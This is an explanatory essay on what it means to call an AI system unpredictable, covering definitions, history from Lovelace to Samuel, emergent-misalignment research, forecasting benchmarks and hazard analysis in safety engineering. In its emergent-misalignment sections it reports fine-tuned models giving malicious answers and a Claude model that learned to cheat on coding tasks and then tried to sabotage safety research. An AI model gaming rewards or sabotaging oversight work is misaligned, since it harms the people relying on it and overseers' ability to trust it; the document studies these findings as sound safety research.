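# What it means to call an AI system unpredictable: broad and narrow definitions and their consequences

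## What a definition of unpredictability has to specify

People call an artificial intelligence (AI) system unpredictable when they cannot say in advance what it will do. They often mean different things by the word, which comes up in debates about weapons, medical software, chatbots and the long-term future of AI. On the broad definition, a system is unpredictable if it produces any outcome that the people concerned did not expect. A narrow definition counts only some of those surprises, such as the ones that the best available forecaster would also have missed, or the ones that come from chance inside the system.

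Both broad and narrow definitions are in use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, uses a fairly broad one. It describes the "predictability problem" as the difficulty of anticipating how an AI system will behave in use, even when it works as designed. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting how well language models will score, defines unpredictability much more narrowly, as the lowest expected error that a stated family of predictors can reach with limited resources.

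The choice of definition can affect how people respond to a failure. Suppose a clinic's note-taking program leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's record. Nobody at the clinic expected that, so on the broad definition the program is unpredictable. But suppose the vendor's test reports show that the program drops a line from about one note in 2,000, and the clinic writes 10,000 notes a year. Anyone who had read the reports would have expected about five omissions a year, without knowing which notes they would affect. A manager who uses the broad definition may look for a less erratic program, while one who asks what the reports already showed will more likely have a nurse check the allergy line.

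### Terms from machine learning and statistics

Most current AI systems are built around a trained model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers repeatedly adjust the weights to improve a numerical score called the loss. Unlike the programmers of conventional software, they do not write instructions for what the system should do in each case. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) says that this way of building systems makes them "inherently unpredictable", meaning that we cannot reliably determine what actions they will take to achieve their objectives.

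A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Software then usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same system may therefore give different answers to the same task, which is called run-to-run variation. Operators can reduce this variation a good deal by having the software always pick the most probable option.

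Deployment is when people start using a trained system for real work. Some deployed systems are AI agents, which take actions such as running code or sending messages, look at the results, and act again until the task is finished. Each action changes the situation the agent faces next, so a small difference early in a run can grow into a large one.

Conditions in deployment rarely match those in training. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that is trained on data with one distribution and then applied to data with another, perhaps because the population is different or the sensor has a different resolution. This mismatch, called distribution shift, affects forecasts of a system's behaviour as well as the system itself, because the forecasts usually rest on tests under the old conditions.

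Statisticians also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process and remains even for a predictor who knows the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and learning more can reduce it. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a study of how users judge AI systems, notes that the variances from the two sources add up to the total variance. For example, a tester might think a model's true pass rate on a task is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the overall chance of a pass is 0.7 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.17 is aleatoric (the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5) and 0.04 is epistemic (the variance of the pass rate itself). If several hundred trials show that the rate is 0.9, the epistemic part falls to nearly zero and an aleatoric variance of 0.09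 remains.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* states both that language models are inherently unpredictable and that thorough evaluation can reduce the predictability problem. Distinguishing the tester's ignorance about a model from the randomness in its outputs helps reconcile these claims, because evaluation reduces only the ignorance.

### Five questions

Anyone who calls a system unpredictable makes assumptions, often without noticing, about who is predicting, what they want to predict, when they have to predict it, what information and resources they have, and how precise they need to be.

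A definition of unpredictability has to specify who or what is predicting, which may be a user, a developer, an outside tester or another computer program. *Perceived System Predictability* began by asking 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, without mentioning prediction, to see whether they would bring it up themselves. Some liked a system to be slightly unpredictable, and one mentioned racing games in which the player cannot tell a computer driver from a human one. The programmer who wrote that driver may know exactly when it brakes, so the driver can be unpredictable to the player but not to the programmer.

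The target is what the predictor tries to predict, such as an exact output, success on a task, or the number of accidents in a year. Aguirre's target is the actions a system takes while pursuing its objective, while the target in *PredictaBoard* is a model's scores. Evidence that a model's scores are easy to forecast therefore does little to address Aguirre's worry.

Timing matters because a correct prediction can arrive too late to be useful. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Lead time also affects how hard the prediction is. A tester may need a forecast months before release, while someone monitoring an agent needs one only moments before its next action and has much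 more information by then.

A definition also has to specify what the predictor knows and how much computing it can use. The random draws in a language model usually come from a generator that calculates them from a starting number, the seed. A predictor with the weights, the prompt, the seed and an identical machine can in principle reproduce an answer word for word by running the system, but a user at the chat window cannot. Whether uncertainty about an answer counts as chance or ignorance therefore depends on what information the predictor may use. *PredictaBoard* makes such limits explicit by giving its predictors a computing budget and restricting their information, which can exclude the model's own outputs.

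Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes an older case. Turing had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that took in one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number, and thought a thousand years of observation would be too little. But someone who had the program and time to work through it could work out every reply.

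A definition of unpredictability has to specify how precise a forecast must be. Turing compared a digital computer with a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities and makes small errors. The digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when calculating π, but it could give the right sort of answer by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities (for example, 0.55 for 3.14). The analyser is therefore unpredictable if the forecast has to match every digit, but predictable enough for someone who needs π only to within a few hundredths.

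A chess program's moves can be hard to predict even when the result of the game is easy to predict. A club player facing Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, cannot consistently predict its next move. Anyone who could do so throughout a game could play as well as Stockfish by choosing the move they predicted it would make in each position. Yet the club player can predict before the game, with near certainty, that Stockfish will win. That forecast requires only the record of how programs this strong perform against club players.

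Changing any of the other answers also changes the verdict. Someone with a second copy of Stockfish, set to run in exactly the same way, can find out its next move, and a strong player without a computer can often name three candidate moves that include it. The forecast that Stockfish will win holds because everyone knows the program's goal and because the game is played under the same rules as the games that made up its record. With an AI agent working in a company, people may not know its goal, and the conditions may differ from those in which it built its record.

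### Unreliability, randomness, opacity and autonomy

Unpredictability is often confused with four other properties, one of which is unreliability. An unreliable system fails often, but its failures may be easy to foresee. For example, a speech recogniser that garbles every recording made in a noisy street is unreliable but quite predictable. Doyle and colleagues, who built their glossary from the concerns of an international expert panel, distinguish the two for this reason. Their entry also shows how easily the terms are confused. It defines unpredictability, evidently by mistake, as the *ability* to predict what an AI system will do, and it describes predictability partly as accuracy on a task, which is a measure of performance.

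Randomness is neither sufficient nor necessary for unpredictability. Dice are random, but a casino can forecast its yearly takings from them fairly well. Turing's Manchester program followed fixed rules, but outsiders could not predict what it would do. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) argues that the exact state of every circuit in a computer may determine what happens next, while a coarser description, in terms of the system's goals and options, leaves several continuations open. Most predictors have only the coarse description, so learning that the circuits are deterministic does not help them much.

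Opacity, the difficulty of seeing or understanding how a system arrives at its outputs, is different from unpredictability. The workings of a lottery machine with glass walls are visible, but its results are still unpredictable. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to know little of what went on inside it but still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives unpredictability and lack of explainability separate headings, though it traces the unpredictability partly to the "black box" character of neural networks. That causal claim is reasonable, because people who cannot see inside a system lose one way of predicting it, though they keep others, such as its track record.

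Autonomy, the capacity to act without a person directing each step, is also distinct from unpredictability. List dislikes alcoholic drinks and orders a non-alcoholic one at every restaurant. Friends can predict the order, but it is still List's own choice. Likewise, a warehouse robot that plans its own route and always takes the shortest one is both autonomous and predictable.

### From Lovelace to Samuel

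The argument about whether machines can surprise their makers is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. Lovelace wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers turned this into the claim that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do, but Turing points out in a footnote that the word "only" is not in Lovelace's sentence. Lovelace hoped the engine would produce numbers that people had found too laborious to work out. The remark is about where a result comes from, so a person can accept it without knowing what the result will be.

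Turing responded to a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, by writing, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He was surprised because he calculated too little or too hastily, as when he assumed that the voltage at one point in a circuit ought to equal the voltage at another and then forgot he had assumed it. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind presented with a fact grasps all its consequences at once. His reply is good but limited, since surprises of this sort would disappear if the predictor took more care.

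Wiener went further in 1960, warning that machines can and do transcend some of their designers' limitations, and may therefore be dangerous as well as effective. Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they could build, but argued that this understanding might come long after the machine had finished its task. As evidence, Wiener cited an IBM checkers program that adjusted its own strategy by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, with tactics that Wiener called "quite unforeseen".

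That programmer was Arthur Samuel, whose own figure was 8 or 10 hours. He had supplied the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, and left the program to learn how much weight to give each one. In September 1960 he replied in *Science*, which had published Wiener's article. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

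Samuel and Wiener agreed about the program but disagreed about what its victories meant, and Samuel's explanation of them supports Wiener more than Samuel seems to have noticed. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports Samuel's view that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it finish in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. If so, no person could have worked out its play during the game, even though every move followed from what Samuel had put in. Samuel's principle is more persuasive about who should answer for what a machine does, although courts have their own test for that, foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the maker's position would have anticipated that kind of harm.

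## The broad definition: any outcome that nobody expected

Under the broad definition, an outcome is unpredictable if the people concerned did not expect it, whatever their reason and whether or not the outcome was a mistake.

A sensible reading of this definition covers outcomes that matter to someone and that the people concerned either never thought of or dismissed as too unlikely to plan for. If "expect" meant giving an outcome a probability above one half, every roll of a fair die would be unexpected, since each face has a probability of one in six. The outcome also cannot be described too finely, because almost nobody expects the exact wording of a chatbot's answer.

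The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, published a similar definition in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an AI system predictable to the extent that people can say what it will do. An outcome is unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen it when the system was deployed, even if it follows logically from how the system works. The definition therefore covers correct outcomes as well as errors. The paper argues that even a system with no detectable design errors may produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted and unforeseeable at deployment. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, produced a correct but unwanted outcome when it bankrupted its owner by doing exactly what its program required.

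The CETaS definition is slightly narrower than the broad one because it excludes outcomes that people could have foreseen but didn't. It is also easier to use before deployment, because a manager can ask then which outcomes are foreseeable. The broad definition, read literally, applies to a system only after it has surprised somebody.

### Why count every surprise

The main argument for the broad definition is that people have to deal with an unexpected outcome before they know its cause, which researchers may dispute for years. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, described a good example on the podcast AXRP (2025). His group fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by giving it a small amount of extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and gives no warning. The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. When the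 researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis.

The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on a few questions the group chose because they showed the effect well, and about 6% of the time on a set of questions fixed in advance. The original model gave almost none in thousands of attempts. The group called the effect emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" usually means behaviour that conflicts with what a system's developers or users want.

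Evans tentatively suggests that training made the assistant's whole character more malicious, because a malicious character is more likely to write insecure code without saying so. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this kind of explanation. They found that models trained this way behave differently from models only told to play an evil character. A company whose fine-tuned model began to praise dictators would have the same problem whether or not Evans is right. If it used "unpredictable" only for surprises with a particular cause, it couldn't tell whether the word applied until researchers agreed on the cause.

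The broad definition also covers surprises on very different scales. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a range from a system's response to a single query to the direction of the whole field several years ahead. For the field as a whole, Aguirre notes that AI systems have passed some benchmarks years before experts predicted they would.

The broad definition also counts pleasant surprises, which is awkward. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that people often use AI because they want original outputs that they could not have predicted. A songwriter who asks a chatbot for a rhyme, for example, wants one they had not already thought of. Supporters of the broad definition can either accept that unpredictability is not always a fault or restrict the definition to unwelcome outcomes. The restriction fits how people talk about safety, but it means that two people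 with identical expectations may disagree about whether a system is unpredictable because they want different things from it.

### The causes it lets in

Taddeo and colleagues argue that nobody can account for every source of error or new behaviour in an AI system, because so many steps go into designing, building and deploying one. The table shows how seven causes could each produce a surprise with the clinic's note-taking program.

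| Cause | What might happen at the clinic | Who might have expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | By chance the program picks an unlikely word and writes "fifteen" where the doctor said "fifty" | The vendor, as a rate but not for a particular note |
| Distribution shift | The vendor tested the program on adults, and it mixes up the speakers when a child and two parents talk at once | Anyone who compared the test recordings with the clinic's patients |
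| Badly specified goal | The vendor rewarded notes that doctors signed without changes, so the program learned to leave out doubtful findings | An engineer who asked what makes a doctor sign quickly |
| New ability | After an update the program understands Polish and starts to record what relatives say privately to each other | Possibly nobody |
| Misuse | A patient recites false symptoms so that the record will support an insurance claim | A fraud investigator |
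| Interaction between systems | The program shortens a drug's name, and the pharmacy's software expands it into a different drug | Someone who tested the two together |
| Users' mistaken beliefs | A doctor assumes that the program checks doses, because it always spells drug names correctly | The vendor, which knows that it does not |

Several of these causes can contribute to one surprise. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans said that a model with emergent misalignment may give a malicious answer to a question on one attempt and a normal answer on the next, because its answers are sampled. Training the same model again on the same data also changes how misaligned it becomes. Evans also described a more realistic version of the experiment, in which a badly specified goal was part of the cause. Researchers at Anthropic trained one of the company's Claude models on coding tasks, some of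 which it could score highly on by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding. When the researchers used it to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

Distribution shift can surprise developers again after they think they have fixed the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless examples into the bad training data and fine-tuning the model afterwards on good behaviour. The treated models could look well behaved on standard tests, but they showed the same broad misalignment as untreated models when a prompt contained features that resembled the original bad data. A developer who had tested only with ordinary prompts would not expect this, although testing with prompts that resembled the bad data would have revealed it.

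### How much of the surprise comes from the observer

That last example suggests the main objection to the broad definition, which is that it measures the observer's ignorance as much as anything about the system. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a study of 90 simulated international crises run with three language models that are now old, describes the models' choice of targets as "concerning and unpredictable". Yet its results contain clear patterns. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models' tolerance for civilian harm, on the study's scale, rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. The models did not change when the study came out, but someone who has read these figures can predict that Llama 3.1 will probably strike more civilian targets than Gemini 2.5, and that the harm will probably grow as a crisis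 goes on.

Research on disasters has dealt with similar problems. In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins discuss events that surprise an organisation even though it had all the information it needed to anticipate them. Their main examples are the attacks of September 11, 2001, which came after years of warnings about weak airline security, and the collapse of the energy company Enron. If the clinic's manager had read the vendor's test reports, done nothing, and then been surprised by a missing allergy, that would be a predictable surprise.

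Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, uses the term "black swan" for an extreme event that is surprising given what people know and believe. He describes three kinds: events that nobody knew were possible, events that somebody knew about but the risk assessors did not, and events that the assessors had listed but thought too unlikely to matter. Emergent misalignment seems to have surprised everyone when Evans's group found it in late 2024, though it was not a catastrophe. The missing allergy surprised only the clinic, since the vendor's reports covered it. The broad definition gives both systems the same label, even though preventing the first surprise would have required a scientific discovery, while the clinic could have prevented the second by spending an afternoon reading the reports.

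Surprise depends partly on what people know about a system, but it can also be evidence about the system itself. Suppose a group of doctors uses two note-taking programs for a year, with the same training and access to test reports for both. One program surprises them every week and the other never does. Since the doctors knew as much about one as the other, the difference must come from the programs or from how well the vendors documented them.

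Supporters of the broad definition can answer the objection by specifying whose expectations count. They can ask whether a competent expert would have been surprised, given the information available on a certain date. Under this version the clinic's program is not unpredictable, because an expert would have read the reports. But once the definition specifies who is predicting, with what information and when, it has become a narrow one. It also leaves open what a competent expert knows, since an expert who has read everything public may still be unaware of a vendor's private test results.

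### Asking experts before they see the result

Evans's group did test whether experts expected emergent misalignment. Before releasing their paper in early 2025, they surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Each respondent judged how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real results and other plausible ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, quotes Evans's summary that researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

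This is a good design because people are bad at remembering what they used to expect. As soon as the paper came out, some readers said they had expected the result all along. One told Evans that it seemed fairly straightforward and, after hearing about the survey, said they disagreed with the researchers surveyed. Another, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. According to thezvi, Fraser predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. That was correct, but it would have fitted many other results equally well.

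Evans has since called the survey "a little survey", so it is better evidence that researchers were generally surprised than of how many were. It may also understate how unprepared they were, because many probably had no expectation either way until they read the hypothesis in the survey. Coming up with the hypothesis was arguably the hard part. Evans's group had trained the model on insecure code for a different project, about whether models can describe their own behaviour. They noticed that it rated itself as poorly aligned with human values, and Jan Betley, the paper's first author, tried some open-ended questions on it out of curiosity. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, told Evans that it would not have occurred to him to run such a test.

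Experts today are in a better position. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question is whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset will make a certain failure, such as deception or flattery, significantly more common. Forecasters must answer before the training takes place. The 426 test cases involved stronger models and other datasets than those used to develop the forecasting methods, and the failure became more common in about 22% of them.

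Leading language models did poorly when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC, the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared as riskier than one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Models that had to forecast how training would change them did worse than chance.

A more structured method reached 0.80. An AI model first read the training data and rated how strongly they pushed towards the failure in question and towards bad behaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula then combined these two ratings with how often the failure had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already showed it. The method's Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), was 0.134. Answering "22%" to every question would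 have scored about 0.17, so the improvement is modest. The outcomes came from multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough guide to how a model behaves in open conversation.

The formula relied almost entirely on the rating for bad behaviour of any kind. Chen and colleagues included that rating because earlier work on emergent misalignment had shown that bad training data can have effects far outside its own topic. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had little reason to include it. The same training run could have been unpredictable to a competent expert in 2024 and fairly predictable to one in 2026, so a definition based on a stated observer must also specify a date.

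Li and colleagues go further and argue that emergent misalignment is "expected generalization". They recorded a model's internal activity on 822 prompts and measured how far it was from the model's average activity on the bad training data. After fine-tuning, the prompts that had been closer to the training data tended to draw more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

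This is strong evidence that the effect follows a pattern, but weaker evidence that anyone should have expected it. The method predicts which prompts will draw the worst answers if training makes the model misaligned, and it requires access to the model's internals. The researchers also reported the layer of each network with the best correlation, which they could identify only after seeing the answers, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

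Specialists who knew the effect well have still been surprised by it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the cure later turned out to be largely due to a difference in the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then well behaved again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which bad behaviours they show, so someone who predicts the rate correctly may still be surprised by what the model does.

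### What ordinary users expect

Most people whom AI systems surprise are not experts, and their expectations follow their own patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked online respondents how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed the respondents how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimates. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a computer program to predict.

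The researchers then compared these expectations with what various models could do. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but less well when mistakes had serious ones. This was because a short interaction with one of the largest models, such as GPT-4, made people overconfident about what else it could do.

Their paper gives an imaginary case that shows how a better model can lead to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. The same user may conclude that the second model can do any mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three types of question, it will get a third of them wrong. Only the second model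 produces an outcome the user did not expect, even though it can do everything the first can and more.

The experiment is a limited guide to real use because respondents did not know which model they were judging and saw only one of its answers at a time, whereas someone who works with a model every day learns its particular weaknesses. GPT-4 is also an old model now, so the result is better evidence of how people generalise than of how reliable current systems are.

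Researchers can also ask users whether they find a system predictable. *Perceived System Predictability* presents a questionnaire of six statements, chosen from a pool of 60, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Users rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the average is their score. The study included two experiments with 200 participants each. In one, participants used a program that judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative, and the researchers varied how random the program was and whether it explained its answers.

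People with higher scores tended to predict the program's answers more accurately. But making the program more random worsened predictions without lowering the scores, and adding explanations changed the scores without changing the accuracy of predictions. Participants who trusted the program more were, if anything, worse at predicting it. Users can therefore feel that they know what a system will do when they do not, and a survey of how they feel would miss this. A clinic that wants to know whether its note-taking program is unpredictable to its doctors would learn more by playing them ten recordings and asking what the program will write, before showing them the notes, than by surveying them.

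## Safety engineering: unknown hazards and unexpected interactions

Before a product enters service, safety engineers carry out a hazard analysis, which lists the ways it could cause harm, and then design against each one. After an accident, they can check the list instead of relying on anyone's memory of what they expected. This gives them a narrow definition, under which an outcome is unpredictable if it is harmful and the analysis did not list it. If a car's sensor fails about as often as the engineers calculated, the failure does not count as unpredictable, even if it surprises the driver.

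A definition based on a list of hazards is inadequate if the list is incomplete. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that car safety standards concentrate on hazards that engineers have already identified, and mostly on crashes. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Often the car did not hit anything. It might stop because it could not handle a situation safely. Stopping made a crash less likely, so an engineer who listed only crashes as hazards would count it as a success, even though it held up the emergency crew.

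### Why analyses miss hazards

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow blamed accidents on the structure of the system. He called interactions complex when parts affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. He called a system tightly coupled when one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people cannot stop a problem from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because most of its problems can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. Perrow thought that systems with both properties, such as nuclear power stations, will eventually have an accident however well people run them.

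His main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, closed valves blocked the backup supply, and a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the relief valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers knew that parts like these could fail, but they had not planned for this combination.

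For Perrow, an accident is unpredictable if several failures combine in a way that nobody anticipated. An accident in which one broken part sets off a known chain of events does not count, however bad the result. He proposed simplifying systems, building in slack, and abandoning technologies whose accidents would be catastrophic, including nuclear power. He distrusted extra safety devices because each one adds interactions.

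Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that an accident can happen without any part failing. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its software, operators, managers and regulators. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, as legs of that kind normally do. The software registered the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs and the software both worked as their designers had specified.

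Leveson's method for finding such problems, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the losses people want to avoid. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it, continue it for too long, or stop it too soon. Then they look for possible causes, such as a controller's inaccurate model of the machine's state. On this view, few accidents are truly unpredictable, and when analysts fail to foresee one, it is usually because they were looking for broken parts.

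Koopman and Widen describe a crash that supports Leveson's argument. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, which braked, struck them and stopped. The robotaxi then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging them underneath. The sequence was unusual, but an analyst who asked when pulling over would be dangerous would very probably have written "when somebody is under the car", without having to imagine how they got there. The company tried to portray the crash as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen.

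John Downer, a sociologist who studies aviation, thinks that even the best analysis would miss some accidents. Every analysis depends on many beliefs about materials, loads and tests, and a few well-supported beliefs turn out to be false. In *737-Cabriolet* (2011), Downer calls the accidents that result "epistemic accidents". His example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988. Boeing's engineers expected a crack in the skin to stop at the reinforcing straps and open a small flap, which would let the air out gradually. Instead, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up and the roof tore away.

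Applying existing knowledge more carefully does not prevent an accident of this kind, so Downer's remedy is experience. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he attributes the safety of airliners largely to manufacturers who change their designs slowly and learn from decades of flights and crashes. But deciding which beliefs were reasonable is difficult. US investigators blamed the Aloha accident mainly on the airline's maintenance programme, which had failed to find extensive damage, and Boeing had already warned airlines about cracks in these joints. Downer's argument is therefore stronger for the belief about how the skin would tear than for the cracks.

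Most AI developers would struggle to copy his remedy, because they change their products far more often than Boeing changes a fuselage. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that each software update to a self-driving car, perhaps every week, may invalidate earlier experience. Changes in the streets can also invalidate it.

These theories can lead to different judgments of the same event. Koopman and Widen mention a group of robotaxis that became stranded, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile phone network. Perrow would probably call this unpredictable and make the cars less dependent on the network. Leveson would say that the analysts should have asked what a car does when it loses its connection. Downer would first ask what evidence the engineers had that the network could handle the demand.

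### ISO 21448 step by step

Carmakers have tried to make the search for unknown hazards routine. Their main standard for this is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles: Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022). It covers vehicles that are dangerous because their specification has gaps or their technology has limits, which the standard calls functional insufficiencies. Faults such as a short circuit or a software bug fall under an older standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 also excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, but it includes misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep while the car steers.

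A triggering condition is the specific circumstance that makes an insufficiency lead to dangerous behaviour. In the standard's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, which is constant. The triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle, perhaps its position on a bend.

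The standard sorts the scenarios that a vehicle may meet into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car passes an ordinary sign, as in tests | Area 2: the car brakes for signs on sharp bends, and the engineers know it |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: the car copes with a type of sign that nobody tested | Area 3: a reflection nobody has thought of would make the car brake |

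Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, go through the standard's clauses in order. For emergency braking, the work would look roughly like this:

1. Engineers specify the function and design the system. They also state its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they intend it to work.
2. They identify dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason, which can cause a collision from behind. They drop a behaviour if people can generally control its effects or if it would do no harm. For the rest, they decide how much risk is acceptable.
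3. They search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. An annex to the standard illustrates Leveson's STPA as one way to do this, as *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) notes.
4. If the risk is too high, they change the system, for example by improving a sensor or restricting where drivers can use the function, and start again.
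5. If it is not, they plan their tests and check the known hazardous scenarios in area 2.
6. They look for the unknown hazardous scenarios in area 3, using long road tests and simulations that vary the conditions systematically or at random.
7. If the remaining risk is acceptable, they recommend release. They then monitor the vehicles on the road and feed any new problems back into the process, a loop that *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) also describes.

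Testing is meant to reduce the risk from area 3 in two ways. A search finds unknown scenarios, and engineers can then fix how the system behaves in them. A long road test measures how often the dangerous behaviour occurs, whatever triggers it.

Betschinske and colleagues explain how the standard sets the length of such a test. In its example, the system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This is a strict limit, because needless braking does not always end in a collision. To find this limit, engineers divide the distance all vehicles cover in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. Suppose the result is one collision per 2 million km. If needless braking occurs independently and at a constant average rate, a system that brakes needlessly once per 2 million km on average has only about a 5% chance of covering 6 million km without doing so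 (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). If a fleet covers 6 million km without needless braking, engineers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit.

This test is valuable because engineers can use it without knowing what makes the car brake, as long as they know which behaviour to count. Records of needless braking across a fleet will show the effect of unknown triggers for that known hazard, but they will not show that the cars also get in the way of fire engines.

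The required test distances also become impractical as the car takes over more of the driving. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 300 million km, the same rule requires 900 million km without one. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many ways of reducing the test driving and found none that could replace it completely. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a newer specification for automated driving. Under this draft, about as much test driving is appropriate for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over as for today's driver-assistance systems. That amount is practical, but developers must then get much of their evidence from sources other than road tests.

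Koopman and Widen object more fundamentally that ISO 21448 assumes engineers can write a complete enough specification before release. The standard does not explain how to check this. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but none for measuring the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

### Why rare surprises survive testing

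The number of hazardous scenarios can be a poor guide to risk. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, whereas risk also depends on how probable and harmful they are. A team could therefore remove thousands of scenarios from area 3 without making the car much safer.

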